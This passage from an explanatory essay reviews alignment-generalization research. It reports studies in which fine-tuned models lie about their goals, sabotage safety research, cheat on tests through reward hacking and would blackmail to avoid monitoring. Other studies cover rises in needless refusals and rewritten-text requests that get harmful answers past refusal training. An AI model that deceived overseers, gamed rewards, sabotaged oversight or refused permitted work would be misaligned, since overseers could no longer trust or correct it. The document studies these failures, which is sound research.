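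This fits poorly with the view that post-training only has to attach a goal to an existing concept. The mathematical model assumes that comparisons reveal nothing about answers nobody has compared, so it does not allow for learning a general concept. If a few comparisons could attach a pretrained network's score to a concept it already had, further comparisons should soon stop helping. The fitted curves imply that they kept helping, though by less and less. However, the judge was also a network, and its preferences may not match any concept the much smaller reward models had.

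Designers can reduce over-optimization by combining several reward models or by using pessimistic scores, as Millidge's argument from caution suggests. They can also keep K small, but that keeps the system close to what it did before, while the sharp left turn is about systems that do things unlike anything in their training. For those systems, K would have to be large, or the new abilities would be of little use.

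### Knowing values and having them

Soares gives little weight to an AI's good answers to moral questions. He thinks aiming a very capable AI at any chosen objective is harder than choosing the objective. In one of his examples, which involves almost no ethics, an AI has to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells but not their molecules, and then do nothing else. A capable AI could understand this request perfectly, but it would be hard to make it want to do that and no more.

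He even agrees with the optimists that designers shouldn't try to write out what goodness is, and could instead point an AI to a process for working out what people value. But he considers this too difficult a goal for humanity's first very capable AI and recommends giving that AI a limited task.

Good answers to moral questions therefore support only half of the optimists' mechanism. They suggest that the world model contains the right concepts, but not that the goal refers to them. A con artist also needs to understand what his victims hope for. Even if the agent on the grid could describe the way to corner A as well as its designers, it would still go to corner B after training. To test whether a system's goal refers to the right concepts, researchers have to look at how it acts when the values it knows people hold conflict with what would otherwise benefit it.

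One reply is that post-training shapes behavior as well as answers. A commenter on *Sharp left turn discourse* argues that language models are trained mostly to understand the world and partly to follow instructions as people mean them, and that developers might build well-behaved agents from such models. But the commenter thinks this is wildly unlikely to succeed without deliberate effort. Developers will probably give agents explicit goals, which will mix with whatever goals training has left in them. The commenter compares an agent reflecting on this mixture to a teenager sorting out inherited drives and the ideals adults have taught. Nobody knows in detail how that would go.

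### Concepts that change as the world model grows

If a goal refers to a concept, it also depends on how that concept changes. Learning about lead paint improves the concept of harm. But the concept of consent developed among people who can persuade each other only some of the time. An AI that can predict exactly which words will make Alice agree to dinner could get a sincere "yes" to almost anything. It isn't obvious whether that would still be consent, and knowing more about how Alice responds doesn't settle it.

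If an AI revises a concept that its goal depends on, the goal might stay attached to the old version, which may no longer fit the situations the AI faces. Or the goal might follow the new version. But the AI may have adopted that version because it predicts people's behavior better, which doesn't make it a better guide to how to treat them.

Some readers of Byrnes's essay are more hopeful. One argues that concepts generalize further than sensations. In this reader's view, human drives depend on sensations such as sweetness because genes can encode little that is more complicated. But modern, educated people mostly express their goals in concepts, and the reader expects most of them to use new powers well. Another reader points out that an AI gets much more detailed information about values than a few basic desires for food and comfort could provide. Language models learn from millions of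 personal stories and other people's reactions to them, court decisions, and thousands of philosophy books.

Both replies give reasons to expect AI developers to do better than Ev, the fictional designer whose humans surprised her. Byrnes agrees that fixing a learned concept as a permanent goal is quite different from what Ev did. He adds that, for the same reason, no historical case shows how such a goal would hold up as an AI changes the way it understands the world.

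### Whether people keep supervising

In Byrnes's comparison of the two camps, much depends on how closely people supervise an AI as its options expand. If the AI makes discoveries alone, its motivation has to persist through every change in its ideas without human help.

Some optimists expect people to stay involved because that is how people use language models now. Byrnes doesn't object to present use, but he expects developers to build AIs that can make open-ended progress on their own. He accepts plans in which AI tools make alignment researchers perhaps 50% more productive. He thinks plans that count on a tenfold increase, or on replacing the researchers, need the dangerous kind of AI, so people would have to solve the alignment problem before those AIs could help solve it.

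Other optimists think an AI could safely work alone because its good motives would last. It would use its creativity to solve problems such as protein design, not to find strange new ways of satisfying its own urges. Byrnes asks how anyone would ensure this. Soares has argued that such open-ended work requires an AI to think about its own thinking, which would lead it to reconsider its goals, but Byrnes isn't sure he accepts that argument. He regards the outcome as neither safe by default nor doomed, and would want to know how the AI acquired its abilities.

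He also doubts that an AI that only solves the problems people give it would be enough for a good future. To end dangerous virus research, an AI would probably have to change officials' minds, and an AI that can persuade people of true things can also persuade them of false ones. The AI would need better judgment than the people who support the research, which it couldn't get from their preferences. The argument that an AI will be safe because it understands what people want doesn't cover an AI that is supposed to question what they want.

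Designers might also shape an AI's motives more directly than Ev could. Byrnes says only that such plans are "not completely certain to cause human extinction". The plans would have to keep working, without later correction, through any number of new ideas and options. In a comment on his essay, he adds that training methods will probably change before such AIs exist, which may give designers less direct control over what an AI wants.

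The same comment considers what obedient AIs would be used for. If they do whatever jobs the economy offers, AIs that care less about obedience will earn more and control more resources. If their job is to design an AI with good values of its own, obedience doesn't give them the ethical judgment to recognize a good design.

A commenter answered that people could supply this judgment themselves by asking the AI what each design would lead to. Byrnes replied that the AI would still choose which facts and comparisons to present, so its own values would shape what people decided. He doesn't see this as a problem if people understand nearly everything the AI does, but in that case they are still working alongside it.

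Byrnes also describes an option he calls a cop-out, which is to accept the process without knowing where it leads, as each generation does when it leaves the future to the next. Designers could give AIs social and moral drives somewhat like those of humans, then accept as good whatever the AIs come to want after learning and reflection. He doesn't think present training methods produce such AIs by default. This option wouldn't require a particular goal to carry over to new situations, but designers would have to choose the right initial drives.

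## How far trained values spread in language models

If post-training attaches a model's goal to a concept the model already has, as the optimists expect, then a little training on one kind of behavior should change the model's behavior in many situations the training didn't cover. Researchers have found this several times since 2025, and in the best-known cases bad behavior spread.

### From insecure code to harmful advice

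In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples. The 6,000 examples were requests for help with Python programs, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the assistant did not mention them. Afterward, the model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

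Betley and colleagues also ran two control experiments. In one, they paired the same requests with secure code. In the other, they kept the insecure code but had the users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned. The model in the second control still learned to write the same flawed code, so the code alone can't explain the spread of misalignment. The researchers suggested that hidden flaws imply a malicious assistant, whereas flaws that a teacher requested do not.

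How often a model trained on insecure code gives misaligned answers depends heavily on how the question is put. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25% when an added instruction told it to format its answer as a Python string. With that instruction, the rate was still 22% when only 20% of the training data was insecure code.

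In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. So the misalignment spread to subjects far from cooking, but only when something in the question was related to the poisonous recipes.

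This finding also weakens one of the original controls. Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, then asked it the eight questions as if they were class materials. On average, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none when they asked the questions plainly. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, and models trained on secure code didn't show it.

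Misalignment can also spread from training on subjects other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

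Wang and colleagues got a similar result with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote its own answers, and a grader rewarded wrong ones. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than thousands of written examples. They conclude that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

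In these experiments, researchers chose bad data on purpose, but in a November 2025 study, an Anthropic team led by Monte MacDiarmid looked at a fault that can arise in ordinary training. The models practiced on programming tasks from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning, some of which allowed *reward hacking*, or getting the reward without doing the work. The researchers made sure the models knew about the possible cheats. Around the time the models learned to cheat, they also began to misbehave in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to undermine safety research.

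Owain Evans, whose group discovered emergent misalignment, described two of the results to Qureshi. When a user asked one of these models about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, but that people wouldn't like this answer. It then told the user that its goal was to be a helpful and harmless assistant. In the other, researchers asked a model to help with safety research in a real codebase, and it tried to sabotage the work.

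The most reliable remedy in the study was *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The models still learned to cheat but did not become broadly misaligned. Cheating with permission, like writing insecure code for the teacher who requests it, does not imply a badly behaved assistant.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated both findings with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with wrong tests, so models had to cheat to pass. They combined ten measures of misconduct into one score, including whether the model would blackmail someone to prevent monitoring or frame a colleague to gain influence. Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the training run. Models that had permission to cheat scored about the same as models that never learned to.

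A team at the UK AI Security Institute also found that reward hacking led to other misconduct, but found no benefit from inoculation prompting. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

Some misconduct can also remain after inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer trivia wrongly and everything else truthfully. When they then asked the model their eight questions with the same instruction, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. They didn't test reinforcement learning, so the rates could differ in training like Anthropic's.

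In both lines of research, a trait that a model learned in one narrow task affected its behavior in situations where nobody had trained it to behave badly. That counts against the idea that learned behavior stays tied to the situations used in training. However, as with the raters who preferred flattery, the training taught the wrong thing, so these aren't cases of a good goal failing to carry over to new situations.

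The good conduct that OpenAI had trained into GPT-4o earlier failed to hold after training on 6,000 examples. Reversing the misalignment is just as quick. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed it with 200 harmless examples, at least on their standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 harmless examples and still got misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when they added the Python instruction, about ten times the rate without it.

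### Rewarding good conduct

OpenAI researchers have tried to make good conduct spread in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement-learning data with conversations designed to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The conversations covered 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer, and the model earned reward for meeting them. A comparison model got the same amount of training, all of it on ordinary data.

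The trained model scored 0.61 on new conversations of the same kind, and the comparison model scored 0.41. To see how far the improvement spread, Jagadeesh and colleagues used 53 other tests of deception, cheating, safety and similar matters, which researchers had built independently of this training data. The trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

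Their clearest test of how far trained values spread used only conversations about health for training. The trained model did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by 11.3 points on average. On one of these tests, which gives a model programming problems it can pass only by cheating, the score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Another run left health and science out of the training conversations, and the model still improved on health tests.

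Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether exposure to the topics alone could explain the gains. They trained a comparison model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, and it did not improve significantly. The gains therefore came from what they rewarded. The model trained on good conduct also matched or beat the comparison model on tests of science, mathematics and programming.

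More frequent refusals explain only part of the gain. The trained model refused 24% of the time on the alignment tests, while the comparison model refused 13% of the time. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But on questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better in 19 of 20 tests. It might also have learned to recognize tests and behave well on them, though this is less likely in the 16 tests that used data from real conversations with users. The trained model did better on 14 of those, although the average gain was only 3.6 points.

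The reported uncertainty covers variation between test answers but not between training runs. Runs can differ a good deal, as Jose and Stastny found with their cheating models, so another run might produce somewhat different gains. The tests are also more similar to the training than their topics suggest. Telling a patient that a cited study can't be verified and declining to cheat on a programming test may both depend on a general tendency toward honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and regard it as part of their hypothesis that a few broad traits affect conduct in many fields.

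They also fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice to see whether its good conduct would last. Its score on a test of general misalignment fell by 0.08, while the score of a model from before this reinforcement learning fell by 0.36. However, the second model hadn't had the ordinary reinforcement learning either, so a long period of any reinforcement learning might protect a model just as well.

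### Reading about good conduct

Language models are trained on a lot of text about AI systems that turn against people, and some researchers worry that this teaches models to expect such behavior of themselves. If so, training on stories about well-behaved AI might help. Tice and colleagues found some evidence for both effects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests whether these effects last through the kind of post-training that companies use.

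The researchers used a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. After pretraining, they trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million word fragments) in which an AI faces a choice and acts as its designers would want. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which the AI misbehaves. This stage is called *midtraining* because it comes between pretraining and post-training. A third copy had no midtraining. All three then had the same post-training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

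| Test | Closeness to the documents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from which the documents were developed | Very close | The copy that read about good conduct did best and the one that read about misconduct did worst |
| Multiple-choice questions based on an AI-safety textbook | Slightly less close | The same order, with smaller differences |
| Conversations | Far | The first two copies did about equally well on most tests, and at least as well as the third |
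| Tasks in which the model acts as an agent | Far | No significant difference on average |

On a test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on text about misconduct did better than the one trained on text about good conduct. OpenAI has no good explanation for such results. Any training text about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model, whether the text describes good conduct or misconduct.

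The researchers caution that they tried only one kind of document and that 340 million tokens may be too few. Their negative result applies to fictional scenarios used at one stage of training, and other material might work better.

### Why one effect spread and the other faded

Easier tests probably don't explain the difference between OpenAI's two studies, because the studies shared several kinds of tests. In both, OpenAI asked models about their goals, checked whether they complied with its specification of intended conduct, and gave them programming tasks that invited cheating.

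The training in the two studies differed in at least three ways. In the midtraining study, the model read about what other AIs did, while in the study of beneficial traits it acted and was rewarded for acting well. A long course of mathematics and programming followed the midtraining and may have overwritten its effects, whereas the rewards for good conduct were part of the reinforcement learning, with no further training stage before the main tests. Finally, the midtraining documents told stories about AI, while the rewarded conversations covered realistic problems in many fields.

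*Shallow Beliefs* provides some evidence on the first difference. Jose and Stastny tested whether training on documents could replace inoculation prompting. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct because it helps developers find weaknesses. Afterwards, the model praised reward hacking, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But when it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. Putting the same idea in the training instructions had prevented this spread of misalignment.

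Documents can change the effect of later training, though. Jose and Stastny wrote another 19,000 documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. A model that was trained on them and then learned to cheat gave consequentialist reasons for its moral judgments significantly more often. Learning to cheat without training on the documents first had no such effect. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but have trouble overriding an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that a model picks up in pretraining. They tested this on one model and one set of tasks, and their documents were few compared with the text used in pretraining.

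Training on text may therefore work better before training on conduct than in place of it. That would fit Anthropic's finding that alignment training generalizes further in models that have first been trained on their specification. Nobody has yet isolated the effect of timing. An experiment could reward good conduct first, continue with a long period of ordinary reinforcement learning, and measure how much of the improvement remained.

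### Attempts to foresee the spread

If trained traits spread in a predictable way, developers could check a training plan before using it. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, looked for such regularities among 24 traits, from honesty and cooperation to spitefulness and power-seeking. They worked with three models, two with 9 billion parameters and one with 120 billion. They tried to strengthen each trait in four ways: by instruction, by showing the model a few examples, by fine-tuning on 50 examples and by reinforcement learning. Then they measured all the other traits. The *spillover* from trait A to trait B is

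S(A → B) = score on B after strengthening A − score on B before

Scores are in standard deviations, after a transformation that spreads out the two ends of the scale. Average spillover was typically about a quarter as large as the change in the targeted trait.

Several methods partly predicted the spillovers from fine-tuning. The table lists how well each one ranked them, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation.

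| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in human personality | 0.32 |
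| The model's own forecasts | 0.24 |
| The spillover in the reverse direction, from B to A | 0.18 |

The best prediction required running the same experiment on another model. The second row means that much of the spillover had little to do with the trait in question. In one model, fine-tuning on almost anything undid part of the earlier post-training and moved the model back toward its pretrained state. This drift can't explain emergent misalignment, since training on secure code or correct advice didn't cause it. But without such controls, researchers could easily mistake general drift for the spread of a value.

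Training for a good or harmless trait sometimes strengthened a bad one. Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more compliant with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations on average. Fine-tuning a model to claim that it was sentient increased its self-preservation tendency by 1.10 standard deviations. Hunter and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They also acknowledge that none of their examples expressed only one trait, so some of the spillover may come from the examples and not from how the models generalize.

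A narrower question has a more regular answer. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or flattering advice in one field and measured how often they did so in others. Let p be the share of bad answers in the training field and q the share in another field. The two shares followed the relationship

Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p)

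Φ⁻¹ converts a share between 0 and 1 into a position on a standard bell curve. It turns 50% into 0 and stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. α and β are constants for each pair of fields. With invented values of α = −0.8 and β = 0.6, a model that gives bad medical advice 10% of the time would give bad home-repair advice 6% of the time. If it gave bad medical advice 50% of the time, the home-repair rate would be 21%, and at 90% it would be 49%.

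For each pair of fields, the five models fell close to one line, regardless of their size or how long they trained. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, it typically explained 94% of the variation for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice. Changing the learning rate or penalizing large changes to the network moved a model along its line but hardly changed the slope, so less spread came with less learning in the training field.

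Unsafe advice spread less from medicine to home repairs when the researchers trained only the last three layers (a slope of 0.37) than when they trained only the first three (0.63). Flattery, however, spread almost completely to every field whichever layers they trained.

To use the line for a new field, someone must first measure several models there to find α and β. The method can't identify a field that nobody thought to test. For example, it would not have led anyone to ask the model trained on fish recipes about fishing trips. The fields in the study also all involve giving advice.

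### Shared characters or surface conduct

One explanation for this spread is that values spread through concepts or characters that a model learned in pretraining. Evans prefers this account for emergent misalignment. He told Qureshi that a language model plays the part of an assistant, and that training changes what kind of character the assistant is. A generally malicious assistant is a much more familiar character than one that sneaks flaws into Python code but is otherwise honest, because the second kind rarely appears in pretraining text. Evans admits that the explanation is incomplete, because neural networks can also learn narrow, almost memorized behaviors.

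Evidence from inside the networks supports him. Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks a network's activity into millions of features, many of which correspond to recognizable ideas. Among the features that became more active after training on bad advice, they found ten that strongly controlled the misconduct. The most powerful represented a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it improved the misaligned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misconduct rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web pages for text connected with these features, they found many stories about villains and domination.

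A rival explanation is that training changes only what a model says in certain kinds of text. The best evidence for this is that wording can matter more than meaning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless personal details that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with an inoculating instruction to adopt an unexpected character when playing a role. Later, the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often led the models to say that their name was Hitler. A model guided by the meaning of the instruction would have done the opposite. Jose and Stastny's model is another example. It seemed to sincerely believe that cheating was compatible with good conduct, but this belief didn't control what it learned from cheating.

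Neither explanation accounts for all the results. Rewarding honest talk about health reduces cheating on programming tests, and training on the same insecure code does much less damage when a user has asked for it. Both results are hard to explain if training changes only surface conduct. If a single character were responsible for everything, the opposite instruction shouldn't have worked as a trigger, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the same trait should have had more similar side effects than Hunter and colleagues found.

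Dubiński and colleagues suggest a combination, in which models learn several characters and superficial cues help determine which one appears. This fits the evidence best, because it explains why the misconduct is broad and why it depends on a mention of the sea. But almost any change in a model can be described afterward as a new character, so the idea should be judged by how well it predicts changes in advance. When Hunter and colleagues asked Claude to forecast spillover using what psychologists know about human personality, its forecasts were no better than those it made without a theory.

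Even if the account of characters is correct, it doesn't show that the models have goals in the sense of ranking outcomes. Most of the tests ask for a single answer, and a model can answer like a villain without planning anything. The attempted sabotage of safety research is better evidence of a goal because it happened during a longer task. Evans thinks most sophisticated, purposeful behavior in current models comes from the characters they play. He thinks reward hacking may be an exception, since it might reflect a desire for reward that isn't fully part of the assistant's character.

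### A specific target

These results refute a strong version of the asymmetry claim, in which whatever a model learns about values in training carries over only to similar situations. Traits can spread between programming and medicine in either direction. However, the asymmetry claim is about the intended goal, and a trait that spreads widely may be far from what the designers intended.

Evans expects narrow training in ethical conduct to spread just as narrow training in misconduct does. But he points out that developers want something very specific. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, runs to about 100 pages. Nearly any departure from the intended conduct counts as misalignment, whether the model admires dictators or simply doesn't care about people, so training that pushes a model in a roughly bad direction always produces it. Training that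 pushes a model in a roughly good direction may still not produce the specific conduct developers want.

In the study of beneficial traits, the model trained on health conversations became much better at not cheating in programming, but it still scored only 0.40 out of 1. The broader training also made the model refuse more everyday requests, which its designers presumably didn't want. In the experiments of Hunter and colleagues, cooperation extended to helping with harmful requests. A developer who values cooperation still wants limits on it, but the fine-tuning examples didn't show the models what those limits were.

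Developers also need good conduct to be far more reliable than most skills. Evans gives the example of a chatbot with a billion monthly users and a 1-in-1,000 chance of seriously misaligned behavior. If that were the chance for each user, a million people would be affected. Yet a model that wrote correct programs 99.9% of the time would be an extraordinary programmer. This is a good reason to worry more about alignment failures, but it isn't evidence that alignment generalizes less far than skills do. Both could decline by the same proportion in new situations, and the decline in alignment would still do more harm.

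The results are moderately encouraging for the training reading of the claim, which concerns what ordinary training usually produces. Changing 5% of the reinforcement-learning data was enough to improve conduct in fields the new data didn't cover. But ordinary training can also reward cheating by mistake, and what a model learns from that can spread just as widely. The studies provide little evidence about erosion, because none of them kept a model's training on values fixed while its ability grew. They also didn't measure how much of a model's skill remained in the changed situations used to test its values, so they can't show whether skills or values generalize further.

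## Whether ability and alignment survive the same change of conditions

Researchers can test whether a model's skills or values generalize further by measuring both under the same change of conditions. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Li, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) does this by rewriting questions and requests according to fixed rules. The rewritten text looks unlike ordinary language but keeps all the original content, so anyone who knows the rule can restore the original. A model that refuses a harmful request because of its meaning should also refuse the rewritten version, provided the model can read it.

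### Ability and refusals in rewritten text

Models have to learn to read such text first. Before any practice, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini scored zero on every ability test. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it and four smaller open-weight models on rewritten text. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet only examples in the prompt, without changing their weights. They also used GPT-5.3 Instant as a comparison.

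The ability tests had 100 questions each on general knowledge, science and mathematics. To measure alignment, the researchers made 100 harmful requests and counted the unsafe answers. The table shows each fine-tuned model's score on rewritten text as a share of its score in ordinary English. The science scores are reduced by 25 points to account for guessing, and the alignment score is the share of harmful requests that did not get an unsafe answer.

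| Fine-tuned model | Science retained | Mathematics retained | Alignment retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 102% | 106% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B | 146% | 102% | 34% |
| Gemma 7B | 74% | 101% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87% | 6% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 87% | 102% | 112% |

Four of the five models lost about two thirds of their alignment. The fifth, Mistral, had little alignment to lose, since it already gave unsafe answers to 80% of the harmful requests in ordinary English. Ability didn't always survive either, as Qwen's mathematics results show. The table leaves out general knowledge because three of the small models scored only 32% to 37% on that test, not far above guessing. GPT-4.1 mini did better and retained 74%.

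Llama's 146% looks odd because the fine-tuning had cut its science score in ordinary English from 84% to 57%. Relative to the original model, Llama retained about 80% in science and 32% in alignment.

These figures overstate how much alignment the rewriting itself destroyed. A tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful examples in rewritten text, so the models had partly learned to misbehave on such text. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama without any harmful examples, it gave unsafe answers to 1.7% of the requests in ordinary English and 40.3% of those in rewritten text. By the same measure as before, it retained 61% of its alignment and 96% of its ability in mathematics, and it did slightly better in science on rewritten text than in ordinary English.

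Even in that run, only Llama's ability had extra training for the new conditions. Llama had processed about 33 million word fragments of mostly helpful material in the new form, but had not been shown how to refuse in that form. A fairer experiment would train both ability and alignment for the new conditions, or neither.

The results for Gemini are more convincing because its weights never changed. Its rate of unsafe answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0%, while its score on each ability test fell by at most 7.3 percentage points. Li and colleagues report similar trends when the examples in the prompt include nothing harmful. With a different kind of rewriting, unsafe answers rose less, from 1.0% to 23.3%, and Gemini retained 77% of its alignment, 89% of its general knowledge and nearly all of its science and mathematics.

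The gap varies a lot between companies' models. Claude's rate of unsafe answers rose from zero to 12%. GPT-5.3 Instant complied with only one rewritten request in 100 and usually refused in plain English. Some of this difference may come from filters the companies run around their models, so it doesn't necessarily show that one model's values generalize better than another's.

### A different goal or unfamiliar text

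If a model refuses a harmful request in ordinary English but answers it when the text is rewritten, one can describe its goal as "help with everything except requests that look like the ones I learned to refuse". This goal fits the training on ordinary English as well as the intended goal does. Under Shah and colleagues' loose definition, the result could count as goal misgeneralization, but only if the model is still able to do what its designers intended.

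Li and colleagues did not establish that the models recognize harmful instructions in rewritten text. A model might read the text well enough to follow an instruction without noticing that it is harmful. They also leave open whether the models translate the text internally or rely on a shallower mapping. To test whether a model recognizes harm, researchers could ask it, in rewritten text, to sort requests into harmful and harmless. If it sorted them as well as in English and still complied with the harmful ones, a failure to recognize harm couldn't explain its compliance.

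The answers suggest some confusion. In one run without harmful training examples, Llama complied with 41% of the rewritten harmful requests, refused 10%, and gave unclear answers to the other 49%. The retained alignment of 61% counts nearly all of those unclear answers as aligned, although few of them may reflect good values.

A model can also appear aligned because it is incompetent. As the researchers damaged the rewritten text more heavily, Llama's ability fell, and with two of the three kinds of damage it also gave fewer unsafe answers. With the heaviest damage of one kind, it solved about 1% of the mathematics problems and gave almost no unsafe answers, which counts as full retention of alignment under the formula. With the third kind, it solved none of the mathematics problems but still gave unsafe answers to 36% of the harmful requests. Perhaps a model can answer a harmful request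 that it understands only roughly, but needs every digit to solve a mathematics problem.

Behavior other than refusal also got worse. Gemini's rate of choosing a stereotyped answer when the evidence supported no answer rose from 2.0% to 15.7%. Its rate of siding with a user's opinion against the reference answer rose from 52.0% to 68.7%. But if those questions offer two choices, as the paper's example does, random guessing would give 50%, so Gemini had almost no resistance to users' opinions to begin with.

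Safety training most likely tied much of the models' good behavior to the form of the requests they had seen. This is evidence that alignment, in the broad sense, can generalize less far than skill. It is weaker evidence about learned goals, because a model can answer or refuse a single request without ranking outcomes. The ability tests measure how well a model answers questions, not how well it predicts the effects of its actions.

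### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent that skillfully pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in much the same way every time, as the CoinRun agents did when they ran past the coin. An agent that loses its way might do something different on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this difference to study how language models fail. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

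error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of the error, the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the inconsistent part, the scatter of the answers around their average. The paper's main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of the error that comes from variance.

The clearest result is that models' errors become less consistent as their reasoning gets longer. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Both bias (consistent error) and variance (inconsistent error) grew on questions that took longer reasoning, but variance grew faster. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more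 reasoning than usual were about as accurate as the rest, but their errors were much less consistent.

Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors from both bias and variance. On easy questions, their remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, variance shrank more slowly than bias, so the errors became less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models behaved similarly, but Llama 3 models did not on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

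Averaging several answers to the same question divides the variance by the number of answers but leaves bias unchanged. This is practical for a quiz, but averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. They make an exception for badly chosen training objectives, because a more capable model would pursue such an objective more reliably, and the objective would become the main source of its errors.

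### Whether the objective or its pursuit comes first

The same paper includes a small experiment on the order in which a network learns an objective and the ability to pursue it. The researchers wrote a program that moves a point in small steps toward the bottom of a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions. They trained networks with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate the program's steps. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

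As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it over many steps. The asymmetry claim, read as a claim about training, would predict the reverse, that networks acquire general ability more reliably than the intended goal.

But the program demonstrated one objective correctly at every step, and the networks started from the same kinds of places in training and testing, so no proxy goal fitted the data equally well. The experiment shows that a network can learn a clearly demonstrated objective early, but the asymmetry claim is about objectives that training leaves ambiguous.

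It is also doubtful that bias measures the objective here. The networks always took the step they assigned the highest probability, so a given starting point always led to the same endpoint, and the variance had to come from differences between starting points. If every path stopped halfway to the bottom, on its own side of the bowl, the endpoints would average out close to the bottom, and bias would be near zero even though every path had failed in the same way. RobertM (2026) makes a related argument in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that small networks showed bias because they weren't able to follow the program, which is not evidence of what they were inclined to do.

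### What the ratio leaves out

A consistent wrong answer to a chemistry question counts as bias, although it probably comes from a false belief. The short version on Anthropic's blog contrasts incoherence with "systematic misalignment", as if all consistent error came from wrong goals. An agent with the right goal but a wrong world model would also fail consistently, like the Doom controller that relied on tricks that worked only in its world model's version of the game.

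RobertM also objects that the ratio is a poor measure of danger, because most of a model's error can be inconsistent even when its total error is tiny. A simple example supports him. Suppose a model acts as intended 99 times out of 100 and does the same harmful thing the other time. On the Brier score, a squared-error measure that the paper also uses, 99% of this model's error counts as inconsistent. If it did the harmful thing every time, the figure would be zero. Rare sabotage would therefore look incoherent even if the model carried it out skillfully.

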